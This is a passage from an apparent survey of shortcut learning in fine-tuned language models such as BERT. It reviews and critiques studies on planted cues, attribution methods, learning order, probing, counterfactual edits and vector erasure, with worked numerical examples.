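When experimenters plant a cue, they know how it relates to the label. The word "honestly" is clearly not a legitimate reason to give a beer five stars, whereas people can disagree about whether "awesome" is a legitimate cue in a film review. Experimenters can also vary how often the cue appears and repeat the experiment to measure how much of a change in accuracy comes from the cue. Later work uses the same advantage to track planted tokens from one epoch to the next.

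A drawback of planted cues is that they are usually much stronger than natural ones. They often agree with 90% to 100% of the labels, whereas "never" in MNLI goes with contradiction an estimated 59% of the time. A model that relies on a cue at 99% may not rely on one at 59%, and an experiment at the higher rate can't show whether it does.

Natural data also contains several cues at once. In the template experiments, every counterexample supports the same core feature, so a handful can be enough for a model to learn it. In MNLI, a model can use a negation cue to fit about half of the counterexamples to the overlap heuristic, so counting them all would overstate the evidence for the core feature. Planting a word in real reviews also leaves their existing cues in place.

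The core feature is the hardest part to carry over. To calculate relative extractability, researchers need to label the core feature separately from the cue and measure the core feature's MDL. This is easy when the feature is the form of a verb, but harder in NLI, where it is the whole relation between two sentences and a cue such as "not" can be part of that relation.

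## Tracking what the model relies on during fine-tuning

The claim that shortcuts make fine-tuning fast means that the model learns shortcut cues before core features, and that accuracy would rise more slowly without those cues. Testing only the finished model can't settle either point, so researchers compare copies of the model saved during training, or train it on increasing amounts of data and see what changes.

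Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) make the claim most directly in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*. They conclude that BERT picks up shortcuts within the first few iterations and that this makes the training loss drop quickly. The 2022 survey cited in the introduction, which has the same first author, gives a similar account.

### Scoring words with integrated gradients

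Du and colleagues used attribution scores for individual words. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the label's probability changes when a word's vector changes slightly. Gradients can be misleading when the model is confident. Suppose *x* runs from 0, where the word "not" is absent, to 1, where it is fully present, and a classifier gives contradiction a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−6*x*)). Adding the word raises the probability from 50% to 99.8%. But the curve is almost flat at *x* = 1, where the gradient is only 0.015, so the word appears to have little effect.

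*Integrated gradients* solves this problem by averaging the gradient along the whole path from a blank input *x*′ to the real input *x*:

attribution of *x*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *f* is the model's probability for the label, and α goes from 0 at the blank input to 1 at the real one. In the example, the attribution equals the rise in probability, 0.498. With many inputs, the attributions add up to the total change in *f*. Du and colleagues approximated the integral by averaging over 50 points on the path.

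In a text, each *x*ᵢ is one number in a word's vector. Du and colleagues used zeros as the blank input. They treated the attributions for a word's numbers as a vector and used its length as the word's score. This removes the sign, so a word that lowers the label's probability can score as high as one that raises it.

They also applied the method only to the last part of the model, a small recurrent network on top of BERT, so the path started at BERT's output instead of at the words themselves. By that point, BERT has mixed information from both sentences into every vector, so a high score for "not" could come from the word itself or from a clash with the premise that BERT has already detected.

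For each label, Du and colleagues ranked the words in the training set by local mutual information, which favours frequent words associated with the label. They called the top 5% the head of the distribution and counted how often the words with the highest attribution scores were in the head.

| Training set | Highest-scoring word is in the head | At least one of the top two | At least one of the top three |
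|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 25.3% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| FEVER | 10.8% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

They take these figures as evidence that BERT relies too much on words that correlate with the labels. However, they don't say how often a randomly chosen word would be in the head. That rate could be high, because the head includes stop words, punctuation and numbers, which make up much of any English sentence.

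The table gives a reason to doubt that BERT relies mainly on label-correlated words. If it did, the highest-scoring word should be the one most likely to be in the head. On MNLI, the highest-scoring word is in the head in 25.3% of examples. In another 26.0% (51.3% minus 25.3%), the second-highest word is in the head and the highest is not, so the second-highest is in the head at least slightly more often. On FEVER, the figures are 10.8% for the highest and at least 16.1% for the second-highest.

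The position of the highest-scoring word is better evidence. That word was in the hypothesis for 94.6% of contradictions, 96.3% of neutral pairs and 75.8% of entailments, although the hypothesis is usually the shorter sentence. We would expect this from a model that uses cues in the hypothesis. But a model that compares the two sentences might also give the most weight to the word in the hypothesis that conflicts with the premise.

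Integrated gradients can also miss the words that most affect a prediction. In *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested four attribution methods by deleting up to ten of the highest-scoring words and measuring the average drop in the predicted label's probability. For BERT on SNLI, the drop was 0.34 with integrated gradients and 0.82 with sampling Shapley, a method that averages a word's effect over random subsets of the other words.

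### Which examples the model learns first

To test the order of learning, Du and colleagues gave every MNLI training example a shortcut score, the sum of two numbers:

- *u* is 1 if either of the example's two highest-scoring words is in the head, and 0 otherwise.
- *v* measures how similar the word scores are in the model after one epoch and in the final model, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the two models predict different labels.

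One study split the training set into a high-scoring "shortcut" half and a low-scoring "hard" half, trained a model on one half and then the other, and measured validation accuracy ten times during the first epoch. When the shortcut half came first, accuracy rose while the model trained on that half and fell while it trained on the hard half. The study concludes that a model trained on shuffled examples also learns the shortcut examples first.

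The definition of *v* partly assumes this conclusion. Suppose BERT correctly classifies a pair from its meaning after one epoch and still uses the same words at the end of training. Then *v* is close to 1, and the pair gets a higher shortcut score even though BERT used no cue.

This circularity probably had little effect on the split. An example with *u* = 1 has a total of at least 1, and an example with *u* = 0 has a total of at most 1. Since *u* is 1 for 51.3% of the examples, dividing them into equal halves separates them almost entirely by *u*, and *v* matters only for the 1.3% or so near the boundary. The experiment therefore mostly compares examples that have a head word among their top two with examples that don't, and the chance level of this measure is unknown.

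The two halves may also contain different proportions of each label, which Du and colleagues don't report. If head words more often rank highly in entailments, for instance, the hard half would contain too few entailments. Training on it could reduce validation accuracy even if its examples were no harder.

Another problem is that the experiment may not have involved fine-tuning. Du and colleagues froze BERT's weights during the first epoch so that the new classifier's random weights wouldn't disturb them. They plotted the ordering experiment over that same epoch and don't mention making an exception for it. If they froze BERT there too, the curves show how fast a new recurrent classifier learns from fixed pretrained vectors. That is useful evidence about extractability, but not about what BERT learns when its weights can change.

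*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoided the circularity by defining shortcuts before training. The models had to find the answer to a question such as "When did Luther graduate?" in a passage. In the challenging version, the passage says that he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so a model has to connect "graduate" with receiving a degree to choose the right date. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about 1501, so a model can pick the only date. In a second dataset, the shortcut was to look for a sentence that shared most of its words with the question.

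They trained BERT and BiDAF, an older network without BERT's pretraining, on mixtures in which 10% or 90% of the questions were shortcut versions. In every case, scores on the shortcut versions of the test questions at first rose faster than scores on the other versions, and then the gap levelled off or shrank slightly. For BiDAF trained with 10% shortcut versions, the gap peaked at 27 points and later fell to 24.

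This is much better evidence that models learn shortcuts first, but the gap overstates their reliance on them. The shortcut passage about Luther contains fewer wrong dates, so a model just beginning to recognise paraphrases would also do better on it.

Lai and colleagues also found that training on shortcut questions hurt performance on challenging ones. BiDAF's F1 score on challenging questions was 69% when it trained only on challenging versions and 55% when 90% of its training questions were shortcut versions. Their explanation is much the same as that of gradient starvation theory. However, the total number of training questions stayed the same, so the second model also had only a tenth as many challenging questions to learn from.

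### Training on very little data

Chen and colleagues studied early learning by fine-tuning BERT on small fractions of a dataset. They used sampling Shapley to score words and find those most strongly associated with each predicted label. The table shows their results for the negative label in IMDB film reviews.

| Training reviews | Accuracy | Words most associated with "unfavourable" |
|---|---|---|
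| 0 | 49.7% | Mostly odd words and fragments, such as "capitalism" and "lynch" |
| 9 | 60.3% | Very common words unrelated to opinion |
| About 100 | 84.7% | "Bad", "not", "no", "worst" |

Chen and colleagues warn that gains from a few examples can come from irrelevant words. This explanation fits the first ten points of accuracy gain well. But accuracy rose another 24 points as the number of training reviews grew from 9 to about 100, and by then the model was using words that express opinions.

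The results for natural language inference look worse. Chen and colleagues trained models on SNLI's photo captions and also tested them on MNLI, which covers many other kinds of text.

| SNLI training pairs | BERT, SNLI | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, SNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 275 | 63.2% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 42.4% |
| About 550 | 69.1% | 38.3% | 77.0% | 54.7% |
| About 2,750 | 77.6% | 55.4% | 83.8% | 66.9% |
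| About 5,500 | 80.3% | 58.8% | 85.4% | 70.5% |

With 550 pairs, BERT was 36 points above chance on SNLI but only five points above it on MNLI. Most of what it had learned worked only on SNLI's captions, as we would expect if it had picked up cues such as "sleeping". Alternatively, it may have learned something more general but with thresholds that didn't suit other texts, since it almost never predicted one of the three labels on MNLI. RoBERTa's early gains transferred much better, so its extra pretraining seems to have made more general features accessible from the start.

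These models were trained repeatedly on the same few examples, so they are not equivalent to checkpoints from an ordinary run. Full fine-tuning on SNLI with batches of 32 would use 550 different pairs in its first 18 steps.

### Changes from one epoch to the next

In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues recorded the probability that RoBERTa gave to each training example's correct label after every epoch of fine-tuning. The mean of an example's probabilities across epochs is its *confidence*, and their standard deviation is its *variability*. The following three examples are invented.

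| Probability of the correct label after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Region of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |

Many of the hard-to-learn examples were mislabeled. Training on only the most ambiguous third of the data gave roughly the same in-distribution accuracy as training on all of it, and usually better out-of-distribution accuracy. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues selected far fewer ambiguous examples, training could fail unless they added some easy ones.

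Easy examples therefore help training get started, but the map doesn't show why they are easy. RoBERTa could assign a probability of 0.90 to the right label after one epoch because the hypothesis contains "not" or because the model already detects the contradiction with the premise.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracks changes in the words a model uses instead of changes in its confidence. The method computes attribution scores for the same 500 validation examples after every epoch. It then calculates the explanation drift *D*ₜ, which is 1 minus the average rank correlation between the scores after epochs *t* − 1 and *t*. A low drift means that the words kept roughly the same order of importance. The "stabilization point" is the earliest epoch *t* at which

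(*D*ₜ + *D*ₜ₊₁)/2 ≤ median(*D*₂, ..., *D*₅)

Dhayalkar fine-tuned DistilBERT and MiniLM, two smaller relatives of BERT, for five epochs on two tasks. Every run reached its stabilization point at epoch 3, and accuracy changed little afterwards. Dhayalkar concludes that the evidence a model relies on becomes stable early in training.

However, the definition guarantees this result whenever drift falls steadily. Five epochs give four drift values, and if each is lower than the one before, their median is the average of *D*₃ and *D*₄. The rule computes this same average at epoch 3, so the condition holds there. It can't hold at epoch 2, where the rule averages *D*₂ and *D*₃, because *D*₂ is larger than *D*₄.

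For example, drifts of 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 have a median of 0.25. The average is 0.40 at epoch 2 and 0.25 at epoch 3, so the point is epoch 3. Drifts of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 also give epoch 3, even though the word rankings would then be almost unrelated from one epoch to the next. The finding that the point was always epoch 3 therefore adds nothing to the observation that drift fell. The method also can't detect changes within the first epoch, when most of the improvement in accuracy usually happens.

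Dhayalkar's experiment with planted cues is more informative. In the training set, 80% of the examples began with a made-up token that matched the label, while the validation examples had none. The token's share of the total attribution peaked near epoch 3 in the plotted runs. If the early gains had come mainly from the token, we might expect its share to peak in the first epoch. But the plots show one seed per setting, and Dhayalkar didn't test the models with the wrong token to measure how much they relied on it.

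The models also learned to do most of the task without the token. DistilBERT's best accuracy on film reviews without tokens was 89.9%, compared with 91.2% after normal training. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, it was 84.6%, compared with 88.9%. The 20% of training examples without a token were probably important, since the model could fit them only by using the text.

### Where in the network the shortcut appears

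Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, looked for word-overlap heuristics inside BERT-large. They fine-tuned it on between 25 and 16,000 MNLI pairs, using only entailments and contradictions, for five epochs with batches of 8. They then trained a probe to predict the correct label from the vectors in layer 23 of 24, and tested it on examples from MNLI and from HANS, the challenge set for overlap heuristics. Chance accuracy was 50%.

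| Fine-tuning data | Steps | Probe accuracy, MNLI | Probe accuracy, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 25 MNLI pairs | 20 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 100 MNLI pairs | 65 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 MNLI pairs | 625 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 8,000 MNLI pairs | 5,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 16,000 MNLI pairs | 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

They interpret the gap between the MNLI and HANS scores as reliance on overlap heuristics, and conclude that these heuristics are absent from the pretrained model and emerge with more than 1,000 fine-tuning examples. On this reading, the shortcut does not produce the earliest gains. With 1,000 examples, the MNLI score had already risen by 12 points and the HANS score by nine, and there was almost no gap between them.

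The gap at 8,000 pairs comes mainly from a 12-point fall in the HANS score, while the MNLI score rose by only two points. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux call the fall unexpected and note that it was smaller in layer 24. Between 8,000 and 16,000 pairs, both scores rose by about the same amount, so the gap stopped growing.

The number of training steps also rises from 20 to 10,000 as the number of examples grows, so the gap might depend on longer training instead of more data. Training on 1,000 pairs for 40 epochs would take 5,000 steps, as many as the run with 8,000 pairs, and would help separate the two effects. Mosbach and colleagues made a similar comparison when they studied failed runs on small datasets, and found that the number of steps mattered more.

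A probe's accuracy shows what information the vectors contain, which can differ from what the model uses. After fine-tuning on 16,000 pairs, the probe scored 0.72 on HANS, but the model's own predictions on HANS were still at about chance. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the model keeps some relevant information that it doesn't use in its predictions.

For the same reason, the HANS score can't rule out that the pretrained model tends to use overlap. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so a probe trained on those pairs can't use overlap to predict the label. The probe could use other regularities in the HANS templates, which might explain why it scored slightly higher on HANS than on MNLI.

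In the models trained on 8,000 and 16,000 pairs, the probe's accuracy stayed below 0.6 through the first 19 layers. From layer 20, it rose sharply on MNLI but only a little on HANS, and the gap was largest in the last five layers. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on MNLI hardly needs to change BERT's lower layers.

Vision models show a different pattern. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained image classifiers on clean data and on data with a planted or strengthened cue, such as a digit in the corner of each picture. They measured how much each part of a network contributed to the errors the cue caused.

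Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of clean test images after training on clean images, and 45% after training on images with the cue. If its early layers train on clean images and its later layers on images with the cue, the error rate might be 25%. Training the early layers with the cue as well would raise it to 45%. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute this 20-point difference to the early layers and call it *spurious feature encoding*. In the reverse test, the early layers train with the cue and the later layers without it. Any increase over the original 5% error rate measures *core feature forgetting*, the loss of useful information in the early layers.

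The damage came from more than one block of layers. Layers near the input contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and layers near the output mostly by forgetting core features. The pattern varied considerably with the dataset and type of network.

These results may be consistent with those for BERT, because a digit in the corner is easy to detect in an early layer, whereas overlap between two sentences requires a comparison. The methods also measure different things. A probe can show that the gap becomes visible in layer 20, but the changes that produced it could have begun earlier. Tsoy and Konstantinov's method hasn't been an option for MNLI because it requires a matching version of the training data without the cue.

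### From order to cause

Models often learn a cue early, but the cue may still do little to speed up training. Testing this requires removing the cue and measuring how long training takes without it. Lai and colleagues came close to this test when they trained BERT separately on the shortcut and challenging versions of their questions. BERT reached an F1 score of 90% on the training set after 250 steps with the shortcut versions and 350 steps with the challenging ones. The shortcut saved about 100 steps, but BERT also learned the challenging questions quickly.

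The challenging questions also seemed to need more of the model's capacity. Lai and colleagues blocked some of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vectors, so that the output layer could use only the rest. BERT reached 91% on the shortcut versions with 96 numbers left, but needed 384 to do the same on the challenging ones. These scores come from the training questions, so some of the difference may reflect how easily BERT could memorise the answers. The challenging passages also contained more possible answers, which alone could slow learning.

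A model can even depend completely on a cue that has almost no effect on the speed of training. Du and colleagues added an unusual quotation mark to the start of the hypothesis in 10% of MNLI's entailment examples, or about 3% of the training set. They fine-tuned DistilBERT and then added the mark to every example in a difficult MNLI test set. The model labelled all of them as entailment. On ordinary validation examples without the mark, it scored 82.0%, compared with 82.4% after normal training. A cue in 3% of the training examples can't account for much of the rise in average accuracy. Du and colleagues tested only the finished model, so we don't know when it learned the cue.

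Blocking a shortcut during training tests more directly whether the model needs it. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, did this with language models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They first removed the questions the original model could consistently answer without the video. They then fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights and tested it with and without the video. Any accuracy it gained without the video had to come from cues in the text.

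| Model | Accuracy with video | Accuracy without video |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Normal fine-tuning | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuning with the shortcut suppressed | 89.2% | about 25% |

During normal fine-tuning, accuracy without the video was already far above chance after the first epoch, so the model learned the shortcut early. Shin and colleagues suppressed it by blocking weight changes in the directions that the model uses most for text without video. This removed about four fifths of the accuracy gain without the video and almost none of the accuracy gain with it. Blocking the same number of random directions had no such effect.

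The model therefore didn't need the shortcut to reach its final accuracy. But Shin and colleagues don't compare learning curves, so the shortcut could still have helped the model reach that accuracy sooner. Video models are also very different from BERT, and the video may contain a clearer alternative to the cue than MNLI's sentences do.

The order of learning can also depend on pretraining. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* compared two versions of an image network on a task with dogs, cats and a shortcut. Without pretraining, the shortcut was more available than the true label throughout training, and the network relied on it. After pretraining on ImageNet, whose labelled photographs include dogs and cats, the true label was more available from the start, and the network relied more on that. For a task this close to the pretraining data, fast learning came mostly from core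 features. Nobody has made the same comparison for the overlap heuristics in MNLI, where the core feature is much further from anything BERT learned by filling in missing words.

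## Testing whether a trained model uses a cue

The claim that a model uses a cue is about the model's output, but much of the evidence for such claims concerns only the training data or the model's vectors. A cue that predicts the label in the training data may not be present in the vectors, and a cue that is present in the vectors may not affect the output.

Suppose all the unfavourable reviews in a training set are in capitals and no others are. The cue predicts every label, but the "uncased" version of BERT converts all text to lower case before processing it, so its vectors contain no information about capitals.

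BERT encodes phrase boundaries but doesn't seem to use them in its final layer. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to identify words that start a phrase. The probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When they erased this information from BERT's final vectors, BERT's accuracy at predicting words stayed at about 94%. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) also found that probes could detect a grammatical property about equally well whether or not the model's task required it.

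A model's output can depend on a cue that fine-tuning never linked to the label, as Sakib and colleagues found with gender in tests on clinical notes.

### Counterfactual edits

The introduction's test for reliance on "not" was to remove the word without changing the correct label. Researchers call the edited input a *counterfactual* and measure how much the edit changes the model's output. The probabilities below for the bamboo-stick premise are invented.

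| Hypothesis | Probability of contradiction |
|---|---|
| "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | 0.94 |
| "A woman is giving all her sticks away for free." | 0.71 |

The probability falls by 23 points. The model still predicts contradiction, so a comparison of accuracy would miss the change.

One pair proves little, because the edit also changed the verb and added the word "free". Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of such accidents, unless they tend to push the probability in the same direction. A paired t-test then checks whether the average could easily be chance:

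*t* = mean shift / (*s*/√*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the shifts and *n* is the number of pairs. Suppose the mean shift is −8 points and *s* is 28. With 400 pairs, *t* is −5.7, which chance would almost never produce. With 25 pairs, *t* is −1.4, and chance alone would produce a value that far from zero about one time in six. The same average effect can pass or fail depending only on how many pairs the researchers have.

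### How UNMASK finds and tests cues

Counterfactual edits require someone to name the cue first. UNMASK, the 2026 method by Ravuru and Srivastava, uses language models both to propose cues and to write the edits. For MNLI, they started with 5,000 training pairs:

1. GPT-4o receives the pairs in batches of 40, without labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidates.
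2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if not. After the removal of duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
3. A program runs every pattern on all 5,000 pairs. It looks for associations with a label in 70% of the pairs, correcting for the number of tests, and repeats the test on the other 30%. The odds ratio has to be at least 1.5 both times. The ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision go forward.
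4. The researchers screen the trained model on counterexamples. For a contradiction cue, they check whether the model predicts contradiction more often on non-contradictions with the cue than on pairs without it.
5. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the cue and keep the label. A program confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing the intended label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
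6. The researchers measure how the edits change the model's probability for the cue's label. They count the cue as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the t-test is significant at the 1% level.

All ten cues passed the screen on both BERT and RoBERTa. The edits confirmed nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and they confirmed the same cues with all three random seeds. The table shows six of the ten.

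| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | BERT's average shift | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 points | Both |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
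| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the cue in the last row as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee use. The general point is right, but this cue is a poor example. Its average shift for BERT was almost the same as the one for negation words, and slightly larger when measured in standard deviations (0.32 against 0.28). It failed the test because only 27 distinct pairs were available. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, but they seem to have calculated this at the usual 5% significance level. At their 1% level, the chance would be only about 15%.

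RoBERTa's result for the cue in the row above is a better example. The cue has an odds ratio of 5.4, but removing it left RoBERTa's probabilities almost unchanged on average (*t* = −0.11). The same edits clearly lowered BERT's.

### Edits that change more or less than the cue

The largest shift in the table comes from the cue that requires the most rewriting. To leave a hypothesis with at most two words in common with its premise, GPT-4o has to replace most of the hypothesis, including words like "the" and "is". BERT may be less confident afterward because the paraphrase is harder to match with the premise, not because it was counting shared words.

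The original pairs also came from MNLI's training set, which the models had trained on for up to five epochs. A model may be more confident about a sentence it was trained on than about any rewritten version. Equally large edits that leave the cue in place would be a good control, but Ravuru and Srivastava don't report one. RoBERTa's near-zero shift does show that edits don't always lower a model's confidence.

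Some edits change the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the label, 45 of 50 for NLI and 49 of 50 for toxic comments. Even this error rate matters because the effects are small. If 10% of the edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs, and the probability of contradiction from a model that ignores the cue fell by 70 percentage points on those pairs, its average would fall by 7 points. The real errors were milder, such as changing "never" to "rarely", so they probably explain only part of the shifts.

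An edit can also leave part of the cue in place. In the example Ravuru and Srivastava print, the hypothesis claims that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because "no one" knows the style. GPT-4o changed this to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The program accepted the edit as free of negation because its word list includes "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT treats "cannot" like "can't", the edit understates BERT's reliance on negation.

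The same edit removed four overlapping cues at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured shift is an upper bound on what each cue contributes. This holds only if the edit removes the cue.

### The missing effect of sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on BERT models trained on the film-review datasets SST-2 and IMDB, with one seed each. The cues it found were groups of opinion words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Five groups on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average shift was −0.3 points on SST-2 and −0.7 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because they regard sentiment words as the surface form of the label. They take the result as a sign that the verification step works.

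But if reviews express their labels through sentiment words, a good classifier *should* depend on them. The more likely reason for the tiny shifts is that the edits had to preserve the sentiment. GPT-4o's instructions forbid simply substituting a synonym, but to remove "superb" from "The acting is superb" and keep the review favourable, it still has to praise the acting in another way, perhaps with "The acting could hardly be better."

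A model that identifies praise by its meaning would give both versions about the same probability, but so would a crude model that adds up scores for thousands of favourable and unfavourable phrases. IMDB reviews are also long, averaging 231 tokens, so the edit usually leaves most of a review's opinion words in place.

The null result therefore shows that BERT doesn't need these particular words when the rest of the review expresses the same opinion. It doesn't establish the claim in Ravuru and Srivastava's appendix that BERT has "learned to ignore" them. When they erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB word groups from BERT's vectors, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Erasure can remove much more than the intended words, but we would hardly expect such a large drop if BERT ignored them.

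Their results on toxic comments also conflict with their explanation. One of the cues they confirmed was a group of insults, including "idiot" and "stupid". Insults express toxicity much as "superb" expresses praise, so by the same reasoning, removing them should have had little effect. But removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points, the largest shift for any cue. It may be harder to keep a comment clearly toxic without its insults than to keep a review favourable without "superb". The size of a shift seems to depend partly on how easily an editor can express the label in other words.

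The sentiment edits are more useful as a control, because they show that rewriting a text doesn't automatically lower BERT's confidence. To test whether a model relies on "superb", researchers could put the word in negative reviews, such as "A superb cast, wasted on a dreadful script."

### Comparing attributions across datasets

Another way to find cues without naming them in advance is to compare the words that matter to a model on two datasets for the same task. "Good" should matter in reviews of films and restaurants alike, but "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, turned this idea into a three-step method:

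1. They score each word by how much attention BERT's final layer pays to it when computing the vector for the output layer. They average the scores over the dataset and lower those of rare words.
2. They run the same model on another dataset and look for words that rank much higher on the original one.
3. They replace each suspect with similar words and measure the drop in accuracy. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" switched the prediction from unfavourable to favourable.

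The test includes the replacement step because genuinely relevant words can also be specific to one subject. For example, "delicious" matters in restaurant reviews and rarely appears in film reviews, but replacing it with a synonym should not change a sound model's prediction.

Crowd workers then judged whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. Wang and colleagues counted a word as a true shortcut if the workers judged it irrelevant to the sentiment. The table shows the share of words counted as true shortcuts.

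| Dataset | Attention only | With the comparison | With replacements as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp (mostly restaurants) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages measure whether the words are irrelevant to the task, not whether the model depends on them. Every word on the kitchen list, which included "utensils" and the brand name "Pyrex", counted as a true shortcut. But on kitchen reviews containing such words, masking them at test time changed the model's accuracy only from 99.15% to 99.21%, so the model evidently didn't need them.

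A test with a known cue is more convincing. Wang and colleagues used biographies of surgeons and physicians from which earlier researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender a cue to profession. Wang and colleagues' top 50 words included 9 of the 12 gendered words on the earlier researchers' list.

The comparison can't detect a cue that both datasets share. For instance, the word "not" would look like a genuine feature in a comparison of SNLI and MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava make the same objection.

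The replacement step can miss shortcuts too. BERT's shortcut in Zhou and colleagues' experiments covered country names as a category, so swapping one country for another would leave it intact. A replacement can also change the meaning, as when "iPhone" becomes "ipod". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention scores are an uncertain guide to how a model reaches its prediction. They got similar precision with integrated gradients, but the crowd workers' judgements can't show which method better reflects the model's decisions.

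### Erasing a cue from the vectors

Elazar and colleagues intervened on the model's vectors instead of the text. Their method, *amnesic probing*, uses linear probes to find the directions that encode a property and then erases them. If *w* is such a direction with length 1, the new vector is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

"Amnesic Probing" repeatedly trained linear probes to predict a linguistic property from BERT's representations and erased the directions the probes used, until no linear probe could do better than always choosing the most common answer. It then measured how well BERT's output layer still predicted words. There were two controls. The first erased the same number of random directions. The second gave the model the correct values of the property again and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

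"Amnesic Probing" concluded that BERT uses parts of speech and grammatical relations to predict words. Erasing information about grammatical relations from BERT's vectors cut its accuracy from 94% to 7%. But this meant removing 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions cut accuracy almost as far, to 12%.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with methods that alter the model's representations less. For each class, mean projection erases only one direction, the one between that class's average vector and the average of the other classes. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any erasure.

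| Property erased | Original method | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, random erasure did more damage than targeted erasure for two of the three properties, so those results gave no evidence that BERT uses them. With mean projection, targeted erasure did clearly more damage for all three. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues therefore support the conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the apparent importance of grammatical relations fell from about 85 points to 15. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linearly readable information about a property, gave similar results.

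These experiments tested BERT on its original word-filling task. Using erasure to find shortcuts in a fine-tuned classifier is harder because a shortcut cue is correlated with the label. Suppose a vector has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the hypothesis contains "not" and −1 otherwise. The second is 1 if the pair is a contradiction and −1 otherwise. A classifier that uses only the second number does not use the cue.

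Suppose that seven eighths of the pairs with "not" are contradictions, and one eighth of the pairs without it are. The average vector is (1, 0.75) with the cue and (−1, −0.75) without it. Mean projection therefore erases the direction (0.8, 0.6), which mixes the cue with the core feature. A contradiction with "not" moves from (1, 1) to (−0.12, 0.16), so the classifier's output falls from 1 to 0.16. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on "not".

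In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove a similar result for the original method. Under certain conditions, a probe trained to detect the cue also uses core features, even when the cue's features alone would give perfect accuracy, because using both gives the probe a larger margin. In their experiments, which included MNLI, erasure removed more of the core features as the correlation between cue and label increased, until the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

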